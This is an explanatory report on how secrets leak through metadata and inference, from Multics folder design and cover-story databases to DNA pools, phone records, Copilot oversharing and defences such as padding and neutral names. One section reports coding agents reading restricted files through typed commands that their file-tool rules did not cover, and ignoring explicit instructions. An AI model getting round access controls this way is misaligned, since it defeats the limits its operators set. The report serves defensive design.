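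Shim and colleagues prove that protected information can't reach an unauthorized recipient unless the second model wrongly approves a message. That model checks for content that someone could derive from a protected record, so it might well block a story about a stringed instrument when the secret is "violin". But it would probably approve a list of random numbers that leaves out 47 because 47 is the secret. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend keeping sensitive records out of any prompt used to write text for outsiders. That would prevent such traces, but the assistant then couldn't use the records to help with the task.

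## How have institutions with access tiers responded to inference?

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force ran separate computers for Secret and Top Secret work, which was expensive because it left much of their capacity idle. It wanted to put both kinds of work on one machine running Multics, an operating system that let many people share a computer. Top Secret files would then be in the same storage used by people with only a Secret clearance, so the designers had to decide how much of the files' names, sizes and dates those users could see.

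### Secret folders in Multics

*Design for Multics Security Enhancements* (Whitmore, Bensoussan and colleagues, 1973) set the goal that, as far as was practical, sharing a machine should give two people with different clearances no way to pass information that they wouldn't have had on separate machines.

The design enforces two rules from the Bell–LaPadula model, a mathematical description of military secrecy from the same period. A program may not read a file above its user's clearance ("no read up") or write to a file below it ("no write down"). The second rule guards against a Trojan horse, a program that does something useful while secretly working for its author. If a Top Secret user runs one, it can read Top Secret files, but it can't copy them to a file that an author with only Secret clearance could read.

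Folders complicate this because a folder holds a record of everything inside it. For a Top Secret folder inside a Secret one, Whitmore and colleagues decided separately who could see each piece of the inner folder's metadata.

| Metadata of the Top Secret folder | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Name | Secret and Top Secret users |
| Length, dates and list of permitted users | Top Secret users only |
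| Names of the files inside | Top Secret users only |

The design leaves the folder's name visible to prevent a subtler leak. Two items in one folder can't share a name, so a Secret user could discover a hidden name by trying to use it and getting an error. If Top Secret users could change the name, a Trojan horse could send a message through a series of new names. The design therefore lets only someone working at the Secret level choose or change the name.

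File names are safer, because every file must have the same level as the folder that holds it. A lower-level user would see a folder called "Project Heron" but not "Heron_valuation_v7_FINAL.xlsx" or the other two file names. Google Drive's metadata-only scopes reveal much more. The design still assumes that file names contain nothing secret, because file names appeared on the unclassified forms that tracked printed documents.

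Dates could also carry signals, because opening a file normally updates its last-used date. A Trojan horse with Top Secret access could open a Secret file to signal a 1 or leave it unopened to signal a 0, and its author could read the message from the dates. Whitmore and colleagues therefore had the system record only uses by people working at the file's own level. Changing a file also updated the modification dates of all the folders above it, which helped the backup program find changes. The design moved that information to a separate date that only the backup program could see.

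Sizes were harder to hide. Multics kept a running total of the storage used in each folder, including its subfolders, so a growing Top Secret file would have raised the total of the Secret folder above it. The remedy was to give each Top Secret folder its own storage allowance. But the folder's list of contents still counted towards the outer folder's total. That list could fill between 1 and 64 pages of storage, so its length could convey at most

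$$\log_2 64 = 6 \text{ bits}$$

or about one character. Two such folders in the same place could convey only 7 bits, not 12, because a Secret user would see only their combined length. Closing the leak would have meant redesigning how Multics counted storage, so Whitmore and colleagues left it open and suggested logging the creation of such folders.

Nearly all of this work prevents programs from sending deliberate signals. It does little to stop a reader from inferring protected information from a revealing folder name. Tague and Margulies (1985) state in *Multics Security Model* that users cannot infer the existence of a folder above their clearance. They argue that everything inside such a folder is also above the user's clearance, so no file the user can open has the folder's name in its path. This argument doesn't cover the folder's own entry in the listing one level up, which the 1973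 design left visible.

Trusted Solaris 8, a later operating system with similar security labels, hides the names of higher-level files and folders by default, but according to Oracle, an administrator can make them visible. Hiding names protects against a curious reader, but it brings back the problem of the error message when a lower-level user happens to choose a name already in use.

### Cover stories

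Database designers avoided that error message by letting the same record exist in several versions, which they call polyinstantiation. Blaustein, Jajodia and colleagues (1996), in *NCSC Technical Report*, a US government guide to secure databases, explain it with a playful example. Flight 007 is carrying alien spacecraft debris, which is Top Secret. The ground staff have only Secret clearance, but they need to know the route and may watch the crew load the plane. If the database left the cargo field blank, they would probably guess that the cargo is Top Secret and wonder what it is, so the database shows them a cover story.

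| Reader's clearance | Flight | From | To | Cargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 007 | Roswell | Area 51 | Weather balloon debris |
| Top Secret | 007 | Roswell | Area 51 | Alien spacecraft debris |

Now suppose the whole flight is Top Secret, and a Secret-cleared clerk tries to add a different flight with the same number. Sandhu and Jajodia's *Polyinstantiation for Cover Stories* describes how a database can handle this clash. If it rejects the clerk's entry, the clerk learns that a hidden flight has that number. If it replaces the old entry, it destroys Top Secret data. One project proposed blocking all new entries once a secret one existed, which would have stopped honest users from working. With polyinstantiation, the database accepts the clerk's entry and keeps both.

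Designers can also prevent clashes. They can make every record's identifying name visible at the lowest level, much as Multics did with folder names. Or they can reserve some names for secret records, for example by requiring the names of secret starships to begin with certain letters. The database can then reject those names when lower-level users try to use them, without revealing whether any particular ship exists.

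Keeping several versions also causes problems. Blaustein and colleagues warn that one real flight may have several records, none of them correct in every field. People with different clearances may also discuss the same flight without realizing that they are looking at different data. Corrections are more complicated too, because if a Secret user changes the destination, someone has to decide whether to change the Top Secret version as well.

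A lower-level version can be true but vaguer. Sandhu and Jajodia (1990), in *Restricted Polyinstantiation*, reject the view that the technique amounts to lying and argue that careful designers can use it truthfully. *Inference and Cover Stories*, an article from an internal journal of the US National Security Agency (NSA), gives the example of a plane whose cargo is described as "equipment" to someone with a Confidential clearance and "electronic equipment" to someone with a Top Secret one.

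The NSA article also explains that a cover story can fail when the reader can get the truth from other data. In one example, the database describes a reconnaissance flight as a delivery of medical supplies to Europe. But an unclassified table links the flight to its pilot, a second links the pilot to an organization, and a third shows that the organization flies reconnaissance missions. The designer would have to add a second cover story along that chain or reclassify one of the tables.

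In other cases, a true detail in the cover story exposes the secret. For example, an organization called XYZ specializes in Russian, but that specialty is confidential, so its public record lists the specialty as "Language". To be useful, the record also includes XYZ's real phone number. A reader can use the unclassified phone book to find employees who share that number, then look up their education and learn that they studied Russian.

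The article turns this into a test that software can run. A path is a chain of tables that connects one fact to another, and its level is that of the most secret table in the chain. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the direct path from XYZ to its specialty, and *p*<sub>2</sub> be the path that runs through the phone book. The cover story could expose the secret if

$$L(p_1) \not\le L(p_2)$$

which holds here because *p*<sub>1</sub> is confidential and *p*<sub>2</sub> is unclassified. The test can also name the detail that completes the path, in this case the phone number. But it finds only paths that run through the database's own tables, so it would miss a reader who simply knew someone at XYZ.

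A cover story for Project Heron would face the same difficulties. The company could show the agent the workbook as "Annual_tax_valuation.xlsx", but that wouldn't be convincing if the agent could also see that an outside mergers lawyer had last edited it, or that it was stored beside "Retention_pool_draft.docx". The company would have to change every clue that pointed to the deal, and its staff would have to remember which names were real.

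Vaguer wording has had some success against language models. *Reading Is Not Leaking* tested a defence that replaced revealing statements about invented companies with true but less specific ones. This hid a fact from all four models tested when the fact appeared in only one place in a company's public record, and by the study's measure it required 40% less editing than deletion. A gap can itself be a clue, as with the blank cargo field, so the defence allowed deletion only with a stated reason why nobody would read the gap that way. The paper also tested decoys, using records of invented people. These halved the correct answers of the statistical method they were designed to fool, but the effect did not carry over to a second method, which suggests that a cover story may also deceive one reader and not another.

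### When harmless items add up

*Inference and Aggregation Issues In Secure Database Management Systems*, by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, is a companion to the guide that mentions Flight 007. It distinguishes inference from aggregation, the problem that a collection can need more protection than any item in it.

In their guide, Ashby and colleagues list the clues that a user might draw on for an inference, including metadata, the presence or absence of a record, values that change or disappear over time, specialist knowledge and common sense. They point out that a real adversary would use outside knowledge as well as the database, whereas many researchers had simplified the problem by assuming that users would rely only on the database's contents. A language model has a great deal of outside knowledge.

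The guide also distinguishes inferences by their strength. In the strongest kind, a user can formally prove the secret from the data, as a manager could by subtracting one salary total from another. In the second kind, the proof also requires an assumption. In the weakest kind, the data only raises the probability of the secret above some acceptable limit. The Heron listing is an example of the weakest kind.

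Aggregation is manageable when the sensitive part is the link between two pieces of information. A list of employees and a list of salaries may both be harmless, while a table showing who earns what is not. A designer can store the two lists separately and restrict access to the table that connects them. Aggregation is harder to manage when the sensitivity comes from quantity. One line of an agency's phone directory reveals little, but the whole directory shows how large each department is. A user who is allowed to look up any single entry can assemble the directory by copying a few entries each day. Ashby and colleagues described enforcing limits on quantity as an open research problem.

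US rules allow officials to classify a compilation of items that are individually unclassified. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, the compilation must reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the usual standard for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. For example, 40 unclassified supply contracts might together show where the military was building a new base.

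The rule depends on an official noticing the association. That is feasible when someone has deliberately compiled a report or database, but much harder when an agent can list 10,000 folders and assemble a revealing combination that no official has looked at. A company that wanted a similar rule for its own storage would have to review what the whole listing revealed, as well as each name in it.

The same order lets an agency refuse to confirm or deny that it has certain records if their existence is itself classified. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the Hughes Glomar Explorer, a ship the CIA used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The journalist Harriet Phillippi asked for records of the agency's efforts to discourage press reports about the ship, and the CIA would neither confirm nor deny that it had any. In 1976, a federal appeals court required the agency to justify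 such a reply publicly, in as much detail as it could.

Like a refusal in query auditing, this reply protects the secret only if the agency also gives it when there are no records. The downside is that people who make innocent requests can't find out that no records exist.

### Pooled DNA results

Medical researchers look for the genetic causes of a disease by comparing the DNA of people who have it with the DNA of people who don't, at hundreds of thousands of positions where people commonly differ. Until 2008, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of this research, put pooled results online for anyone to use, showing how common each genetic variant was in each group. Researchers needed approval to see any individual's DNA, but publishing averages over a thousand or more people seemed safe.

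In 2008, Nils Homer and colleagues showed that these averages could reveal whether a particular person was in the group. They were studying mixed DNA samples of the kind found at crime scenes. Their method needs the person's own DNA profile, the pooled results, and figures for a similar reference population. At each position *j*, write *Y* for the share of the person's two copies that are of a given variant (0, ½ or 1), *P* for that variant's share in the population, and *M* for its share in the pool. Then calculate

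$$D_j = |Y_j - P_j| - |Y_j - M_j|$$

*D* is positive if the person is closer to the pool than to the population. Its values should average about zero if the person isn't in the pool, and slightly above zero if they are.

The effect at one position is tiny. Suppose a variant accounts for half of all copies in the population, and the person has two copies of it. Including that person in a pool of 1,000 raises the variant's expected share from 50% to 50.05%. But the share also varies by chance by about 1.1 percentage points, depending on who the other 999 people are, so a single position can't show whether the person is in the pool. Over 50,000 independent positions, the chance variation in the average falls to about 0.005 points, a tenth of the effect. Homer and colleagues detected people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA in a mixture.

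Someone with a person's DNA profile could therefore check whether that person was in the group with the disease, and so learn a diagnosis. The attacker must already have the profile, though, and a reference population with different ancestry can produce false matches. These limits made the attack less likely, but they didn't make the averages anonymous.

The NIH removed the pooled results from its public site in August 2008 and required researchers to apply for them, as they already did for individual records. Scientists who wanted to check one variant against many diseases then had to apply for data they could previously download. In November 2018, the NIH made the pooled results of most studies public again. It kept controlled access for studies that the submitting institution designates as sensitive, which can include studies of stigmatized conditions or of small communities whose members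 would be easy to identify.

Individual DNA records stayed under controlled access throughout. In 2025, the NIH tightened the access rules, setting stricter computer-security standards for approved users and barring institutions in several countries, including China and Russia.

The 2018 policy doesn't make the inference harder, because the published averages are as exact as before. The NIH decided that for most studies the benefit to research outweighed a small risk of harm. The Multics designers made a similar trade-off when they left one storage leak open because it could carry little information and would have been hard to close. Under the NIH policy, the institution that submits the data also decides whether it is sensitive, and may not foresee how people will regard a condition in twenty years.

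### Telephone records

American law has long protected the content of a phone call more strongly than the record that the call took place. Police generally need a warrant to listen to a call. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that they didn't need one to record the numbers a robbery suspect dialled, because callers knowingly give those numbers to the phone company.

The NSA relied on this distinction when it collected records of many Americans' domestic calls in bulk. The records contained the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but no names or conversations. When newspapers revealed the program in June 2013, President Obama defended it by saying nobody was listening to people's calls.

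Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell tested how much such records reveal. More than 800 volunteers installed a phone app that collected the records of about 250,000 calls and 1.2 million text messages. The records did not include names, but the researchers identified the person or business behind 82% of a sample of numbers using cheap web searches and public directories.

Some patterns of calls were as informative as a conversation. One volunteer received a long call from a cardiology group, spoke briefly with a medical laboratory, received several short calls from a pharmacy and called the reporting line for a heart monitor. The researchers inferred that this person had an irregular heartbeat, and public information confirmed it. They also correctly inferred that another volunteer owned a particular type of rifle, based on calls to a specialist dealer and a manufacturer's support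 line. A third volunteer made a long early-morning call to her sister and, two days later, several calls to a family-planning clinic. The researchers chose not to ask her whether they had guessed the reason correctly.

These are striking cases that the researchers picked out, so they are not evidence of how often such guesses succeed. They do show that phone records are so revealing because many organizations have a number that people call for only one reason. Such a number indicates what a call was about, much as a descriptive file name indicates what a file contains.

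The study also estimated that one NSA search could originally reach the records of roughly 20 million people, because analysts could go three steps from a suspect, to the suspect's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those people. In January 2014, Obama cut the limit to two steps, which the study estimated would reach about 25,000 people.

In May 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that the law the government had relied on did not authorize bulk collection of phone records. Congress ended the practice the following month with the USA Freedom Act. Under the new system, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to request those connected to a specific suspect. The agency stopped using this system in 2019, and the legal authority for it lapsed in March 2020. Mayer's team published early findings during the debate and the full study in 2016.

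None of these changes ended the legal distinction between metadata and content, but the Supreme Court narrowed it in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). A suspect's phone company had given the FBI 127 days of records showing which masts his phone had used. The court ruled five to four that the government generally needs a warrant for such records. The government had argued that the records placed him only within a broad area, so investigators still had to infer where he had been. The court replied that it had already rejected the idea that "inference insulates a search."

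Under that reasoning, a record's protection can depend on what someone could work out from it as well as on what it contains. But the court limited its ruling to location records and left *Smith v. Maryland* in place, so the numbers a person dials kept their weaker protection, even though the heart patient's calls revealed a diagnosis.

### Copilot and over-broad permissions

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents to answer employees' questions. In a comic video from December 2026, a fictional employee called Brenda asks it to help write her goals for the first quarter. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and advises her to plan around losing her job in February. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports that security researchers have seen similar leaks at real companies.

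Microsoft promises that Copilot shows employees only company data that they already have permission to view. But many employees can view far more than anyone intended. A team may have shared a site with the whole company, created a public link, or given access to a group whose membership nobody has checked for years. Microsoft describes this "oversharing" as one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot, and publishes a guide to fixing it.

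The permissions were too broad before Copilot arrived, but few people took advantage of them. Employees who wanted to find the redundancy plan might have had to search for many hours, and most gave up or never tried. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that monitors AI agents, told John that businesses had relied on the effort of searching to deter curious staff, whereas agents don't get tired or frustrated. He also said his company had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who shouldn't have had it. Zenity sells protection against this problem, and the article gives no count of the cases.

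In Brenda's case, Copilot read a document its permissions allowed it to read and repeated the contents, which isn't inference in the Project Heron sense. The agent in the Heron example never opened a file, and its permissions were exactly what the company intended. Software can also fail to enforce a correct rule, which is a third fault and needs its own remedy. In February 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that a coding error had let Copilot summarize emails labelled confidential, although companies had set policies to prevent this. The emails were in users' own sent and draft folders, so the error didn't by itself show one employee another's mail.

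| What went wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions were too broad | Any employee can open the restructuring plan | Restrict who can read the file |
| Software ignored a correct rule | Copilot summarized emails labelled confidential | Fix the software |
| Permitted information was revealing | File names suggest that a deal is under way | Change or hide the metadata |

A company can tell the first fault from the third by asking whether the assistant would still find or infer the secret if every permission matched the company's intentions. Brenda's Copilot would not find that her job was due to end in February, but the agent that listed the Heron folder would still infer a possible deal.

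Correcting the permissions can also protect a document's content but leave its metadata exposed. Suppose the company stops ordinary employees from opening the restructuring plan but leaves its title in the folder listing. Copilot can no longer tell Brenda when her job will end, but it can still tell her that a final version of the plan exists and that someone didn't want it shared.

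## Which protections work, and what do they cost?

The company could stop Copilot from telling Brenda about the restructuring plan by renaming the file or leaving it out of the listings she sees. Either change would reduce what a reader can infer but make the storage harder to use. The table compares six ways to change a listing.

| Protection | Hides | Leaves visible | Makes harder |
|---|---|---|---|
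| Neutral names | what each file is for | size, dates, folder, editor | sorting or finding files by subject |
| Filtered listings | that a file exists | files the user can read | tidying the hidden files |
| Padded sizes | the exact size | the rough size | exact storage reports |
| Rounded dates | the hour or day of a change | the month | finding the newest draft |
| Flattened folders | where a file is kept | names, sizes, dates | keeping folders in order |
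| Decoys | which files are real | every real file | all work in the folder |

### Neutral names

Replacing a file's name with a neutral code such as "file-4471" removes the most revealing field. Chen and colleagues' model, which saw only file names, did no better than chance when the names were coded. But the people who use the files then need a private index that links each code to a real name. An agent without the index could still find files that nobody had changed since 2019, but it couldn't direct a colleague to the right contract.

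To avoid marking out the secret files, the company would have to rename everything in the board's storage, including the lunch menus.

Linux's built-in encryption system, fscrypt, can encrypt file names as well as contents. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Filesystem-level encryption (fscrypt)*, it protects both if someone obtains a copy of the locked disk, but it doesn't hide sizes, permissions or timestamps. An agent working in an employee's unlocked account still sees the unencrypted names.

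A true but vaguer name is a compromise. If "Heron_valuation_v7_FINAL.xlsx" became "Finance_workbook_7.xlsx", the agent could still file it with other finance documents.

### Filtered listings

Windows file servers can hide files and folders from users who don't have permission to read them. *Access-Based Enumeration (ABE) Concepts (part 1 of 2)*, by Microsoft engineer Hubert, gives the example of a shared drive with 500 files and folders, where a user who may read only five of the folders sees just those five.

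This would remove Project Heron from the agent's listing, but it would also eliminate the metadata-only tier, so the company could not let the agent tidy the folder without letting it read the valuation.

Hubert warns that the filter is "not a security feature", because it changes only the listing, and a separate system decides who can open each file. An administrator can set permissions so that a file disappears from a user's listing but still opens if the user knows its name. The filter also works only over the network, so someone logged on directly to the server sees the unfiltered listing.

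The filter slows the server because it checks every item again for each request. In Hubert's illustration, a server with four processors lists 10,000 links in under 10 milliseconds without the filter and in 300 to 500 milliseconds with it. At 500 milliseconds, more than eight listings a second would create a queue, and a few busy agents could use up much of that capacity. Hubert recommends dividing the links into smaller groups and using the filter only where the company needs it.

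Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* describes a setting that removes chosen sites from company-wide search and Copilot without changing who can open them. Collab365's *Microsoft tightens SharePoint restricted content discovery for Copilot* reports that files from those sites could still appear if the user had recently viewed, edited or shared them. Microsoft (2026) announced a fix in July. Microsoft also warns in its documentation that hiding too much can make search and Copilot work less well.

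### Padded sizes

The simplest way to pad files is to round every size up to a multiple of a fixed block, but *Reducing Metadata Leakage from Encrypted Files and Communication with PURBs* explains why no single block size suits everything. With one-megabyte blocks, a 512-byte message grows about 2,000-fold, while a 700-megabyte film grows by at most one megabyte and is still easy to recognize. Rounding up to the next power of two hides much more, but it made the files in the study's home folders 44% larger on average.

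The paper proposes a rule called Padmé, which uses bigger steps for bigger files. For a file of *L* bytes, it calculates

$$E = \lfloor \log_2 L \rfloor, \qquad S = \lfloor \log_2 E \rfloor + 1$$

and rounds the size up to a multiple of 2<sup>*E*−*S*</sup>:

$$L' = 2^{E-S} \left\lceil \frac{L}{2^{E-S}} \right\rceil$$

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down and ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. In binary, the rule keeps the leading 1 and the next *S* digits and sets the rest to zero.

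The Heron workbook has 1,000,003 bytes, so *E* is 19, *S* is 5 and the step is 2<sup>14</sup>, or 16,384 bytes. Padmé rounds the size up to the next multiple, 62 × 16,384 = 1,015,808 bytes, which adds 1.6%. It allows only 33 sizes between 524,288 and 1,048,576 bytes, so the most that size can reveal within that range falls from about 19 bits of information to about 5.

Padmé increases a file's size by at most 11%, when it pads a 9-byte file to 10 bytes. The table shows how Padmé affects the four collections whose unique sizes the researchers had counted.

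| Collection | Unique sizes before | Unique sizes after | Average increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube videos | 87% | 3% | 2.2% |
| Ubuntu software packages | 83% | 3% | 3.1% |
| Websites | 68% | 6% | 3.1% |
| Files in home folders | 45% | 8% | 3.6% |

About 240,000 of the three million home-folder files still had a unique size. Very large files are the hardest to protect because few others are close to them in size.

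A metadata-only tier can use this rule without storing any filler. The server can keep the workbook at 1,000,003 bytes and report 1,015,808 to the agent, so the only drawback is a less accurate storage report. Real filler is necessary when an observer can measure the encrypted data directly, as with chatbot traffic or a stolen backup.

Padding would also help with "background.pdf", whose size of 4,718,233 bytes matched a rival's annual report. Padmé would round this up to 4,718,592, adding only 359 bytes. If an observer had 10,000 public reports with sizes spread evenly up to ten million bytes, about 130 would share that padded size, so the size would no longer be enough to identify the rival's report. But the observer could still identify it from the file's checksum if the listing included it.

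### Dates, folders and repeated listings

Rounding the date of the workbook's last change to "November 2026" hides that someone may have been working late on a Friday. An agent that archives documents after two years wouldn't need a more exact date, but one looking for the latest of three drafts would. Backup programs need exact times too, so the server would have to keep a second, hidden date for them, as Multics did.

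Flattening the folders into one long list hides the path "Board/2026-11/Project Heron", but it also means the agent can no longer keep the folders in order. Flattening protects little by itself, since two of the three file names begin with "Heron". A company could instead replace each folder's name with a code. The agent could then see which files belonged together, but not that they belonged to the board.

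Repeated listings weaken both padding and rounding. If the workbook grows by 2,000 bytes a night, its padded size rises about once every eight nights, and an agent that lists the folder nightly can estimate the workbook's growth rate. If the rounded date changes from October to November between the listings on 3 and 4 November, the agent knows to within about a day when someone edited the file.

Random padding is weaker than a fixed rule when the same file is listed repeatedly. If the server added a new random amount of up to 16,383 bytes each time it listed an unchanged file, the smallest of 100 reported sizes would be, on average, only about 160 bytes above the true size. Padmé's designers rejected random padding because observers can usually remove it this way, whereas a fixed rule gives the same padded size every time.

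The company could instead give the agent a copy of the listing and update that copy once a month. This would merge each month's changes, but the agent would sometimes try to move files that no longer existed.

### Decoys

Suppose a company with ten deal folders creates 90 fake ones. An observer who can't tell them apart will pick a real one only 10% of the time. But each fake needs believable editors, dates and growth, and staff need to know which folders to ignore. A fake folder about redundancies could also frighten the people who find it.

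Decoys may fool one method of analysis and help another. *Reading Is Not Leaking* tested a planner that added about 14 fake searches per person at misleading hours to disguise when each person woke and went to sleep. The fake searches fooled the method they targeted, which relied on each person's most common hours, while the same number of searches at random times had almost no effect. But a second method, which used the median hour, improved from 16 correct answers out of 32 to 18 because some decoys happened to move the median closer to the truth.

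An observer with an earlier copy of the records could remove the decoys and recover the original answers exactly. Similarly, an agent that had saved last month's listing could filter out decoy deal folders created since then.

A change to the record can itself be a clue. The paper describes investors who had estimated a retailer's sales from its consecutive order numbers. When the retailer began skipping numbers, the investors detected the skipping from their timed counts.

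### Request limits and logs

Limiting how many folders an agent can list each day slows a survey of the whole company. At 50 folders a day, one agent would need 200 days to list 10,000 folders, although ten agents working under separate accounts would need only 20. A limit also reduces how often an agent can compare one listing with the next. It doesn't stop an agent from learning from a single revealing name, because the agent can infer the Heron deal the first time it lists the folder.

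The storage system has to enforce the limit, because agents can get around weaker controls. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, exposing flaws or being exploited. In 77 of them, the rules covered an agent's built-in file tools but not typed commands, so an agent that couldn't read a file with those tools could still read it with a command. The models failed to follow explicit instructions in 56 reports.

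Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that applies access rules to each path, whatever command the agent uses. If no rule covers an access, YoloFS prompts the user, who can make the answer permanent. It records every access that it blocks or prompts the user about. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 approvals per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and success rates were almost identical.

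YoloFS is designed to control reading and changing files. In these tests, agents could list folders and search for file names without asking permission, so an agent could look through many names without leaving an entry in the log. Requiring approval each time could lead users to turn approval off. In 80 of the 290 reports, users had set the agent to proceed without asking, often to avoid answering so many requests.

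Logging every listing without asking for approval would interrupt nobody. It would also have covered Matthew Kluger, who often relied on titles alone. But a log helps only if someone reads it, and an agent that tidies folders legitimately lists thousands of them. The log also needs protection, because a sudden rise in lawyers' visits to one folder is another sign of a deal.

### Testing a release in advance

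A company can try to infer its own secrets before an outsider or an agent does. As a precedent, *Reading Is Not Leaking* cites a military audit that found routine flight filings had let an adversary anticipate a third of bombing missions. Changes to the filings reduced the share to one in twenty.

The paper applies the same approach to public records. Its software lists 128 questions that a rival might ask about a company, such as whether an acquisition is pending. A small neural network marks relevant passages, and fixed rules derive answers from them. The owner can see which sentence supports each answer, change that sentence and run the test again. The software uses no language model and runs on a laptop, so the owner doesn't have to send sensitive material to anyone else.

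The paper's successful test of vaguer wording used this method on 188 facts the researcher had planted in the companies' records. For example, the software replaced "Board of directors" with "senior governance" in a statement about who gives final approval. Adding harmless true sentences instead hid nothing. The queries to the four models cost \$4.25 in total.

Facts with more than one source are harder to hide. Another test used two facts about each of 16 invented people, and each fact appeared in two records. Deleting one of the two records for each fact left all 32 facts recoverable. Deleting both removed the evidence, but guessing the most common answer was still right for 22 of the 32 facts.

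A weak tester can also miss leaks that a stronger one would find. When another model restated the planted facts in unfamiliar wording, the software recovered only 16% of them, or 27% after further training. A company worried about what a current language model could infer should therefore test with one at least as capable. If it uses an outside provider's model, it has to send the provider the listing it wants to protect. It can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, though the best open-weight models are some months behind the best proprietary ones.

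### What remains of Project Heron

The invented odds used earlier for the Heron folder show how much each change would help. They started at 1 to 19 and were multiplied by 3 for the code name, 5 for the NDA, 4 for the valuation and 10 for the retention pool. For the vaguer names, suppose each of the three files is still 1.5 times as common in deal folders as in others.

| What the agent sees | Odds of a deal | Chance of a deal |
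|---|---|---|
| The original listing | 600 to 19 | 97% |
| Padded sizes and rounded dates | 600 to 19 | 97% |
| A neutral name for the NDA only | 120 to 19 | 86% |
| Vaguer names for all three files | about 10 to 19 | 35% |
| Neutral names for all three files | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| Neutral names for the files and project folder | 1 to 19 | 5% |

Padding and rounding don't change these odds because the names already reveal the deal. They matter for other secrets, such as which public report is in the folder and when the work is busiest.

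Even the result in the last row depends on the other fields in the listing. Suppose the listing also shows that an outside mergers lawyer last edited the workbook, and that this is 20 times as common in deal folders as in other folders. The odds that this is a deal folder become 20 to 19, or a 51% chance, although every name is neutral. The company would have to hide the editor too, but then the agent could no longer tell a colleague whom to ask about the file.

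Prior knowledge also changes the result. Someone who has heard a rumour and puts the chance of a deal at 50% would raise it to 75% after seeing only the folder name "Project Heron". Even if all the names were neutral and the editors were hidden, the agent would still know that the board had a folder of three files that someone changed in November. Leaving the folder out of the listing would hide that too, but then someone other than the agent would have to tidy the folder.

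### Rules on using an inference

If a company can't prevent an inference without making its agent useless, it can try to control how the inference is used. Insider-trading law works this way. Kluger could still recognize deals from document titles, but the law let regulators bring a case against him for passing the information on.

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, asked 18 regular ChatGPT users how they felt about inferences drawn from their own conversations. The researchers' software, not ChatGPT, produced the inferences. Participants rated 215 of them, with an average comfort of 4.0 out of 5, but 14 people were uncomfortable with at least one. One participant was surprised by the inference that she might be socially isolated.

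Participants' comfort with an inference depended heavily on who would use it and why. It averaged 3.75 if the AI company used the inference to improve later conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it to choose ads, and 2.34 if outside tools used it when acting on the person's behalf. The study can't separate the effects of who and why, because each question paired one with the other. The group was also small, young and familiar with AI.

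Monteiro and colleagues argue that limiting the data people share can't fully control inference, since people have to reveal something to get help. They suggest giving people control over inferences at three points. When a system forms an inference, the person could accept or reject it. Later, the person could correct it, restrict it or let it expire. Before the system shared it with anyone else, the person could approve or refuse that particular recipient and purpose.

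For Project Heron, the company could let the agent use its guess to keep the folder away from the marketing files, but forbid it to mention the deal to employees or save the guess for its next session. The first two controls work only if the system states its inference. If an agent suggests that an employee postpone a project until the new year but never writes down that a deal is likely, the company has no stated inference to reject or delete.

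Checking what leaves the agent is easier. In *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose a separate program that adjusts each answer to the person asking. In their example, a senior manager gets a detailed financial summary, while a junior analyst gets an overview without figures or client names. They report no test results. To protect the Heron deal, the program would also have to recognize hints about it in answers that quoted no protected document. Information-flow control has a similar problem, because labelling every file name as secret would restrict nearly everything the agent wrote.

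Rules on use work best when misuse leaves evidence and someone can be held responsible. A share trade has a date and an owner, and a company can inspect an agent's emails before they go out. A rule against using a guess about someone's health is much harder to enforce. A manager who had seen the guess could give that person's project to a colleague and offer an ordinary reason, and neither the agent's log nor its messages would show that the guess had influenced the decision.
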